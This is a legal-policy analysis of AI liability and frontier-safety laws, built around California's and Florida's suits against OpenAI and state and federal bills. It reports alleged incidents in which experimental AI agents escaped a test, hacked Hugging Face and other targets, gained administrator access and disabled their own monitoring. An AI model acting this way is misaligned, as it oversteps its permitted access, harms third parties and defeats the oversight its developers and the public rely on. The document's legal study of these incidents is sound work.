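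In the suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office brings consumer protection claims under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and tort claims under the common law, and asserts that it can enforce both in the public interest. PPC Land reports that the ten counts run to more than 80 pages. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and the money OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. The harms it alleges range from suicide and mass shootings to financial fraud and cognitive decline in children.

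The AI LEAD Act would give every state attorney general this role under federal law. Florida's suit suggests that some of them don't need the Act, at least for chatbots. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The allegations about mass shootings are the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because most victims of a shooting have no dealings with the chatbot and a human commits the crime. A ruling that OpenAI shared the blame would help the victims of a larger attack. But Florida might win on the deception counts alone, which would leave the question of causation unresolved.

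### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, puts the number of agents at around 700. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

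California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, whose board the foundation appoints.

In the complaint in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. He rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue. OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but, according to Bonta, deliberately leaves them out of experimental ones. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped.

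Bonta alleges several other attacks by OpenAI's agents. The targets included databases of code that many applications rely on, public information websites, and foreign government databases holding health records. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. These allegations are unproven, although some rest on OpenAI's own disclosures.

The figure that attracted the most attention came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Both Rijo and Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) report that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents.

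*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Rijo points out that the complaint counts losses of control, and that Bonta describes only some of them as attacks on other organizations, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI's agents attacked 80 outside targets. The list could also include an agent that briefly ignored an instruction to stop.

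Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, even a prosecutor with subpoena power had trouble finding out what had happened. But the state's investigation did uncover the 80 incidents, four months after the attack, and the public had not learned of them through SB 53's reporting rules.

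### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The first of Bonta's two claims is under California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. The attorney general can bring this claim without proving that anyone lost money.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty therefore depends on what counts as a violation, which the statute doesn't define.

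| What the court counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A Californian who saw a misleading safety promise, if a million did | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The last row has some precedent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on hundreds of thousands of violations. Judges can set the amount per violation well below the maximum, and few people may have read OpenAI's promises about its test environments. Still, misleading the public could cost OpenAI far more than the attack itself.

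The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone with a computer on the internet, and that governments and businesses shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from it. According to Barmann, Bonta names power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure and banks among the systems at risk.

The public nuisance claim is the more ambitious one. California courts have accepted some broad uses of public nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court made three companies help pay to remove lead paint from homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. Bonta probably stresses what OpenAI knew because of that precedent. Courts elsewhere have been stricter. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it didn't want nuisance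 law to replace product liability.

OpenAI can argue that an attack on one private company doesn't interfere with a public right, and that it has since fixed the problem. The 80 incidents are Bonta's best answer to both points, since they suggest a continuing danger to many networks. They would be more persuasive if the state could show how many reached somebody else's computers.

Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Rijo says the orders would cover how OpenAI tests and monitors its models. Barmann says the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists abatement (removal of the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. The case probably wouldn't compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

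OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the attack the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office.

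Pointing to other developers' breakouts is a weak legal defense because a whole industry can be careless, as the tugboat case shows. The improvements since July matter more because they might persuade a judge that no injunction is necessary, though they can't undo the alleged violations.

### Why Bonta didn't sue under SB 53

Bonta brought neither claim under SB 53, the only Californian statute written specifically for catastrophic risk from frontier models, and he doesn't appear to have explained why. He says in the complaint that OpenAI's technology may be new but California's laws against deception and public harm aren't (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). That passage explains only his confidence in the older laws.

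The text of SB 53 suggests some likely reasons. Bonta's main allegation is that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly, and SB 53 doesn't ban careless testing. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. A state official had said in August that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which OpenAI would have quoted in its defense. Even if Bonta had proved a violation, SB 53's penalty clause would have allowed a fine of up to $1 million but no order to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

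He could still use SB 53 later by citing a breach of it as one of the unlawful practices in his first claim. The California Attorney General's Office also said in its subpoena announcement that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

### A nonprofit sued first

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, had sued OpenAI on September 29 over the same attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which bans knowingly accessing a computer without permission. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

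OpenAI's obvious defense would be that the agents did the hacking and nobody at the company knew about it. A California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as SB 53, partly closes off that defense by preventing developers and users of AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This narrows the gap Weil warned about, in which the law might hold nobody responsible for an agent's crime. But LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and ruling out the autonomy argument doesn't prove what the company's staff knew.

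LASST also has a problem with its right to sue. The computer crime law lets the owner of a computer or its data sue for a loss, and private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property themselves. Hugging Face would have a much easier claim, but it isn't a plaintiff in either suit. A company may have good commercial reasons not to sue one of the largest AI developers, and liability then has no effect unless somebody else has the right to bring the case.

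Four other nonprofits tried to go further by suing on November 12 to halt advanced AI development because of the risk of catastrophe (Hetzscholdt 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). They will probably struggle to show an injury of their own, since the catastrophe they fear hasn't happened.

### How each law would have handled the attack

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the four main laws because the developer, the victim and the rough course of events are known. No court has applied any of these laws to the attack, so the answers below are inferences from the text of each law. They assume that Bonta's allegations are true, that the experimental models were large enough to count as frontier models, and that every law was in force in July 2026.

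| Question | AI LEAD Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a product? | Yes, but OpenAI hadn't sold or released it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Was there an injured claimant? | Perhaps Hugging Face's users, probably not the company | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Was there provable damage? | Required, and probably present | Required for the main penalty unless there was an imminent threat | Not required for a fine | Not required for a fine |
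| Did OpenAI have to report it? | No reporting duty | Probably | Probably not, but arguable | Probably not, but arguable |
| Was there a false statement? | Matters only as a broken promise about a product | Possibly, in a compliance statement | Arguable | Arguable |
| Was there a breach of a duty of care? | Arguable | Arguable | No such duty | No such duty |
| Maximum fine | No amount given | $100 million for a first violation, if training compute cost $1 billion | $3 million for three violations | $7 million for three violations |

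#### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act defines "design" broadly enough to include testing, so it fits Bonta's allegations well. A claimant could argue that a careful company would have contained and monitored these models properly, and those same measures would serve as the reasonable alternative design. Hugging Face's costs for investigating the attack and repairing its systems would be a provable financial loss.

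But Hugging Face is a corporation, and the bill doesn't include corporations in its list of claimants. Users whose data the agents took might sue as individuals if they could show a financial loss or serious distress. A state attorney general could also sue, and would probably be the most effective plaintiff.

Any of them would then have a doubtful strict-liability claim, and perhaps a doubtful careless-design claim, because the model was unreleased. So the federal bill, which is meant to make developers pay for the harm they cause, might not do so in the best-known case of an AI agent harming another company.

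#### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have given the state more legal grounds to act against OpenAI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If the safety protocol required by the bill had included those policies, breaking them would have been a violation, and the damage to Hugging Face might have been enough to trigger the main penalty even though it fell far short of a critical harm.

The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction under the bill, without relying on a broad reading of nuisance law. OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape too.

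The bill's ban on releasing a dangerous model wouldn't have helped, because it didn't apply to evaluation. New York's original RAISE bill had the same exemption. Both legislatures evidently saw testing as a safe way for developers to discover dangers, but the exemption makes sense only if the test environment keeps the model contained.

#### SB 53

A case under SB 53 requires a broken promise, a false statement or a reportable incident, but not a sale, a claimant or any damage.

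Bonta's allegation about internal policies would matter only if OpenAI's published framework stated those policies in specific terms, such as a promise to monitor agents continuously.

OpenAI's assurances about its secure test environments arguably fall under the false-statement rule, since a model that evades its developer's control is one of the dangers SB 53 lists. OpenAI could reply that it made the statements reasonably and in good faith. Bonta's phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open how strong that defense would be. If OpenAI's staff missed the warning signs, they may have honestly believed that their oversight worked, but the defense would be much weaker if they saw the signs and ignored them.

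A later episode may fit the reporting rule better than the attack does. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That might come under SB 53's deception category, and the exclusion for certain tests may not apply because the agents were in internal use. OpenAI may have sent the state a report, but such reports are confidential.

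SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the public about all 80 losses of control. OpenAI could lawfully keep an incident private unless it fell into one of the act's four categories or made a published statement misleading.

#### The RAISE Act

New York's law would produce nearly the same results as California's because the final RAISE Act uses the same definitions. The main difference is that New York's new office could write a rule for reporting near misses, and might have learned of more of the 80 incidents that way.

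#### If people had died

If the same agents had instead disabled a hospital network and 60 patients had died, OpenAI would clearly have had to report it under all three state laws. The families could sue as individuals under the AI LEAD Act, and their losses would be far easier to prove than those of Hugging Face's users. But OpenAI could still argue that strict liability didn't apply because the models were unreleased. If it had broken one promise in its framework, the maximum fine under SB 53 would still be $1 million.

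## Do disclosure laws help or hinder people who sue?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give injured people a claim, but they require developers to publish documents that could help those people sue under other laws. A hospital suing over a cyberattack would normally have to search the developer's files to learn what the company knew about its model. Under the state laws, some of that information is already on the developer's website. Other bills would have made publishing such documents a defense against the suits in which victims could use them.

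### What a framework or incident report can prove

Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital has to show that the danger was foreseeable, and the developer's own framework may be enough to prove it. A company that has published a threshold for autonomous hacking can't easily tell a jury that nobody foresaw an autonomous attack. The hearsay rule wouldn't keep the framework out, because courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it.

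Other companies' frameworks can show what is customary in the industry. If four of the five largest developers promise to monitor their agents around the clock and the fifth doesn't, a jury may well conclude that the fifth was careless. Custom can also help the defense. If all five frameworks are weak, a developer that is sued will argue that it followed industry practice, although that argument failed in the tugboat case.

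A developer's broken promise helps people who sue even more, though how much depends on the state. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's highest court held that a jury could consider police safety rules in deciding whether an officer had driven carefully. New York's highest court was stricter in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that an opera house wasn't negligent merely because it had ignored an internal rule that went beyond reasonable care. A developer that promised an unusually tough test and then skipped it might therefore owe New York a fine without giving the hospital any evidence of negligence.

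The hospital probably couldn't sue over the broken promise itself, because misrepresentation claims usually require the victim to have relied on the statement. A bystander is unlikely to have read the framework.

Incident reports can show that a developer had been warned. If the developer reported in March that an agent had switched off its monitoring, and a similar agent attacked the hospital in June, the hospital could argue that the developer knew of the problem and continued anyway. That might justify punitive damages. Improvements made after the attack would help the hospital less, because courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence.

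California's suit against OpenAI shows how a plaintiff can use a company's disclosures. According to Boone, Attorney General Bonta cites OpenAI's research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Disclosure can also alert people that they may have a claim. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The owners of those datasets might otherwise never have known.

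### Negligence per se

Under negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness, so the victim doesn't have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have acted differently. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that a man who drove his buggy at night without the lights required by state law was negligent for that reason alone. The missing lights still had to have contributed to the collision.

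California's version, in section 669 of its Evidence Code, creates a presumption of negligence if the victim shows four things:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation caused death or injury to a person or property;
- the statute was designed to prevent that kind of occurrence;
- the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

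SB 53 fits this rule in an unusual way because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. These frameworks are internal policies rather than statutes, but a developer that breaks its framework also violates SB 53. The hospital could argue that skipping a promised containment test should count as negligence, just as driving without lights did. The California Legislature listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its concerns in the act's findings, which helps the hospital meet the third condition.

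The developer has a good reply. Courts borrow a standard from a statute because the legislature chose it, but here the company wrote the standard itself. The legislature also said in its findings that it intended to create more transparency, so the developer could argue that SB 53 was designed to provide information, not to prevent cyberattacks. And because SB 53 is about incidents with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, a judge might find that a $10 million attack on one hospital wasn't the kind of event the legislature had in mind. The presumption is therefore most plausible after an incident that meets those thresholds.

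It would also apply only to some violations. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court refused to infer that a chiropractor had been careless because he had no license. A developer that left the list of supported languages out of its transparency report would have a similar defense. A late incident report could matter if a timely one would have led someone to prevent the next attack, but the hospital would have to prove that.

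Neither state's rules on private suits clearly settle the question. SB 53 lets only the attorney general collect its civil penalty, but it doesn't mention other private claims. Its savings clause says the act doesn't limit rights or remedies under existing law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1424* (2026) contains nearly the same clause for the RAISE Act, but the Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) adds that nothing in the act creates a private right of action "associated with violations of this article".

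A New York plaintiff would argue that negligence is an old common-law claim and that the statute only helps to prove it. The developer would answer that this lets private plaintiffs enforce the act indirectly, an argument that some New York courts have accepted for other statutes. California's courts seem more favorable to plaintiffs, though no court appears to have decided the point for either law. Rules made by New York's new AI office would help a plaintiff less than the act itself, because New York courts generally treat a breach of an agency's rule as only some evidence of negligence.

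Section 1427 also preserves the developer's right to blame someone else for the harm. The developer in the hospital case could still blame the hospital's outdated software or the customer who gave the agent its task.

In California, a business that lost money could also try suing under the unfair competition law, which covers practices that other statutes make unlawful. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use it to enforce a federal banking disclosure law, although Congress had repealed that law's own private right to damages. SB 53's savings clause makes a similar argument possible. But private plaintiffs can win only an injunction or the return of money, neither of which would pay for the hospital's repairs.

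### What claimants can't see

Redactions may hide the most useful parts of a framework. The hospital can demand the full version in discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. But to get that far, it needs enough facts to keep a judge from dismissing the case, and those facts may be redacted.

The unredacted text could also be gone before someone sues, because developers have to keep it for only five years. If a company published a framework in January 2026 and someone used one of its downloadable models in an attack in 2032, the company might have lawfully deleted the full text by then, unless it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

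California and New York both exempt critical incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* shows that New York's exemption still applies when the AI office passes a report to another agency. The exemption doesn't make the reports privileged in court, and a claimant could ask the developer for its copy. But a family that has never heard of an incident won't know it has a reason to sue. Both states' annual summaries will be anonymized, and New York's first isn't due until January 2028, a year after California's.

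Fines already give developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Lawsuits add another, since a plaintiff can do little with a promise that is almost impossible to break. SB 53 encourages companies to go beyond industry best practice in their transparency reports but offers them no legal benefit for doing so, and any extra detail could be used as evidence against them in court.

A developer can avoid promising to stop a release, but SB 53 still requires it to explain how it identifies catastrophic capabilities. A framework that discusses biological weapons, even vaguely, shows that the company knew about the danger.

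### Compliance as a defense

A company that has obeyed a safety regulation can normally tell the jury so, but the jury can still find it negligent. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may be driving carelessly. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the US Supreme Court held that a railroad might have to do more at a dangerous crossing than give the warnings required by law.

Obeying a regulation doesn't prove that a company took care, because regulations usually set a minimum and the company often knows about dangers that the regulator has missed. This is especially true of SB 53. Obeying it shows that a developer kept its own promises, which is weak evidence of care if the promises were weak.

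A legislature can change the rule by making compliance a complete defense. Michigan did this for prescription drugs in the 1990s. If federal regulators had approved a drug and its label, patients generally couldn't sue the manufacturer, even if a jury would have found the company careless. The law made exceptions for companies that had misled or bribed the regulators. Michigan repealed it in 2023.

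A defense based on regulatory compliance makes the law more predictable and stops juries from judging a company with the benefit of hindsight, but victims bear the consequences of the regulator's mistakes. It is easier to justify when the regulator has examined the product, as drug regulators do, than when the company has only published a document about itself.

### Illinois's SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly. It defined those harms almost exactly as New York's June 2025 bill had, with the same minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

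To qualify for protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol needed only "a high-level summary" of matters such as testing, thresholds and safeguards. The text didn't require the developer to keep following the protocol after release, so a company that promised to monitor its model and then stopped might have stayed protected.

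A developer with a similar protocol could have qualified for immunity in Illinois by accepting the safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or by letting a US federal agency evaluate its models, even if the models didn't pass. A company that complied with a similar law in another state would also have counted as complying, so obeying SB 53 might have been enough.

OpenAI supported the bill in April. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said such approaches reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic opposed it, and the company's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind doesn't usually excuse it from liability for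 highly dangerous work, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil, who wants developers to face much more liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

The critics are right that the immunity would weaken developers' incentive to invest in safety. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer with $50 billion in assets already faced an expected cost of only $50 million. If every state had adopted SB 3444, that cost would have fallen almost to zero for a developer that wasn't reckless, leaving it no financial reason to buy even a $10 million safeguard. The worry about hindsight is reasonable, but a law that addresses it should require developers to meet a demanding safety standard in return for protection, and SB 3444 let them set their own standard.

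OpenAI changed its position in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report from the newsletter Transformer that quotes written testimony by OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer. She said the company did not support the bill's "liability safe harbor" and had backed the bill because it might help align state and national standards. She also said some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence about the safe harbor for support. This is hard to accept at face value, since immunity was the bill's main effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the audit law that Illinois later enacted.

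SB 3444 did not become law. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### California's SB 813

An early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, from March 2025, would have required more of developers in exchange for protection from liability. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. These organizations would have checked that developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices. Certification would have been a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage caused by the certified system, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

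The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reports that a group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because, they argued, AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, while independent experts could keep revising their standards. Certification was voluntary, and the bill offered developers protection from lawsuits as an incentive to seek it.

The committee's staff thought that rewarding certification with this defense would defeat the purpose, because certified developers would have little reason to look for new dangers and certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. The defense would also have protected companies that used a certified system. In the staff's example, a company notices serious problems with the certified software in its self-driving cars, puts them on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family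 could not have sued the company or the developer.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that companies didn't need immunity if the standards were good, because they could already cite compliance as evidence of care, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights if the standards were bad. The state's Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, partly because it considered terms such as "heightened care" unclear. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

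McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. This was a major retreat, because plaintiffs suing for negligence already have to prove a lack of care, and they could have overcome the presumption with contrary evidence.

Governor Newsom signed a still weaker version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. No developer has to hire one. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

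That is roughly the ordinary rule. The law also bars liability based "solely" on failing to meet such a standard, but a claimant can still use the failure alongside other evidence. SB 813 began as a shield against liability and became a possible source of evidence for both sides. The federal RISE Act still offers immunity in exchange for disclosure, though only where professionals use the AI.

### One claim under three rules

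Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new agent on a simulated hospital network and have senior managers review the results. One agent breaks into the network in 3 of 20 attempts. The managers add a filter, release the agent and publish the test result. Four months later, the agent shuts down a group of real hospitals while doing a routine job for a customer, and 120 patients die. One patient's family sues for $5 million.

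If the law treats disclosure as evidence, the family's lawyer will read the 3-in-20 result to the jury. The developer will reply that it ran the test, told the public and followed its framework. The jury will then have to decide whether a careful company would have released the agent with only a filter to protect hospitals.

A neutral rule would stop both sides from using the published documents or mentioning the disclosure law. The family could still get the internal test records through discovery and argue that the release was careless, but this would take more time and money. The developer could not tell the jury that it had obeyed the law.

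Under a shield like SB 3444, the developer would ask the judge to end the case because it had published its protocol, followed it before release and reported the results. The family could win only by proving the developer had been at least reckless. The test result would help the family because it shows the managers knew about the danger, but the filter suggests they tried to deal with it.

The outcome changes if the developer skipped the test:

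| What the developer did | Disclosure as evidence | Disclosure as neutral | Disclosure as a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the test and released the agent | Jury weighs the published result against the developer's compliance | Jury hears about the internal test records but not about compliance | Family must prove recklessness or intent |
| Skipped the promised test | Family can cite the broken promise and ask for a presumption of negligence | Family must show that a careful company would have run the test | Developer loses the shield, and ordinary negligence law applies |

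The shield does give the developer a strong reason to run the test. If all 120 families have claims worth $5 million each, skipping it exposes the company to $600 million in damages, while SB 53's maximum fine for a broken promise is $1 million. But the company could get the same protection by promising an easier test. And if the attack had killed 99 patients, with no other serious injuries and less than $1 billion in property damage, SB 3444's shield wouldn't have applied, and their families could have sued for ordinary negligence.

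## Would a federal law replace the state statutes?

No federal law has displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The three most serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December 2026 would all let states keep stricter rules. In May 2025, however, the House voted to stop states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. Whether a federal law would also stop injured people from suing depends on its wording, sometimes on a single word.

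### How federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. With express preemption, Congress writes into a statute what states may no longer do. With conflict preemption, a court finds that a company can't obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an accident while California still allowed 15 days. A developer could comply with both laws by reporting within 72 hours, so they would not conflict. But if Congress ordered developers to keep accidents secret and California ordered them to publish, the federal law would override California's, even if it did not mention state law.

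A ban on state "regulation" can also block damages suits, because a company that has to pay damages for lacking a safeguard will probably install one. The Supreme Court made this point in a 1959 labor case, *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon*. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it ruled against a patient whose catheter had burst during a heart procedure. Federal law barred states from adding "requirements" for approved medical devices, and the Court held that the duties behind negligence and strict-liability claims were requirements.

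In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result. A man sued an engine maker after a boat propeller killed his wife. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety, and the Court read that phrase to cover statutes and official rules but not common-law claims. The federal law also had a savings clause that preserved liability at common law.

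However, a savings clause doesn't always protect a state-law claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag despite such a clause, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House's 2025 budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper opposing this moratorium, argues that the bill would have blocked suits over wrongful death, fraud and medical misdiagnosis. Democratic staff presumably wrote the paper, since the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, supported the moratorium. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a self-driving car could have told it to drive 90 miles an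 hour in a school zone without breaking any law the state could enforce.

The paper presents the Supreme Court's position as settled, but it wasn't. The moratorium's phrase "law or regulation" is almost the same as the one in *Sprietsma*, and victims would have relied heavily on that case. But the moratorium's exceptions weaken their argument. They list "civil liability" among the things a state could impose only under certain conditions, which suggests that the drafters meant the ban to cover it.

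One condition was that a generally applicable law had to treat AI the same way as other "models and systems" with "comparable functions". The Senate Commerce Committee paper argues that AI usually replaces a person, so there would often be no comparable system. The conditions in the list of exceptions were also joined by "and", so on a literal reading a state law had to meet all of them, including having the main purpose of making AI easier to deploy, which negligence law does not have.

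A sympathetic judge could still have let ordinary negligence suits proceed, so "total immunity" is an exaggeration. But every victim would have had to argue over the clause before the court considered the facts. A law like SB 53 would not have survived the moratorium, which would not have replaced it with a federal safety rule, as 40 state attorneys general complained in a letter the paper quotes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

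### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried again on December 11, 2025, with an executive order directing White House officials to recommend legislation that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding.

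A president can't preempt state law by order alone. That takes an act of Congress, or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to make one. The order may have discouraged some states, but it didn't stop the ones that mattered most for frontier AI. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, SB 53 took effect on schedule two weeks later, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

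In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the CLAIM Act, responded to the White House's request with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act would have barred states from limiting AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft that covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

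Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption is so sweeping. It is reasonable to judge any preemptive bill by whether its rules are better than the state laws it would replace, including laws that states might have passed later.

Seven weeks after the draft came out, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has narrower preemption than the draft. Nat Purser, US policy director at the AI auditing group AVERI, who had criticized the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases.

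The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows from all three states. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's SB 53, its 72-hour reporting deadline and registration system resemble New York's, and its annual audit resembles Illinois's. The bill creates no claim against developers and relies on published frameworks, so it differs greatly from the AI LEAD Act, despite Congress's reputation for preferring liability.

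The July text divides developers into three tiers. Each higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risk from internal use |
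| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The middle tier would cover some companies that SB 53's revenue test misses. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI but sold only $60 million of products in three years would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not in California. A laboratory with no sales would not have to publish one under either.

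A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules, including minimum requirements for frameworks. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This seems backward. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to build equally capable models, so a threshold meant to catch dangerous models should be able to fall.

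### What the FRONTIER Act adds to the state approach

The federal bill would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. If the models were large enough, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face and presumably many of its other losses of control.

A developer of any tier that broke the bill's transparency rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. SB 53 doesn't clearly allow daily fines and doesn't fine small developers at all. In an earlier example, a developer with $20 billion in revenue saved about $77 million by skipping a promised two-week test. If a court treated the missing test as a continuing violation, the maximum federal fine would exceed that saving after about 77 days. The attorney general could also seek an injunction ordering the company to comply, which might matter more than the fine.

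State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, collect the same fines and seek the same injunctions. They would have to notify the US attorney general, and a federal suit by that office over the same violations would put theirs on hold. California and New York would lose much of their power to write the rules but could still help enforce them.

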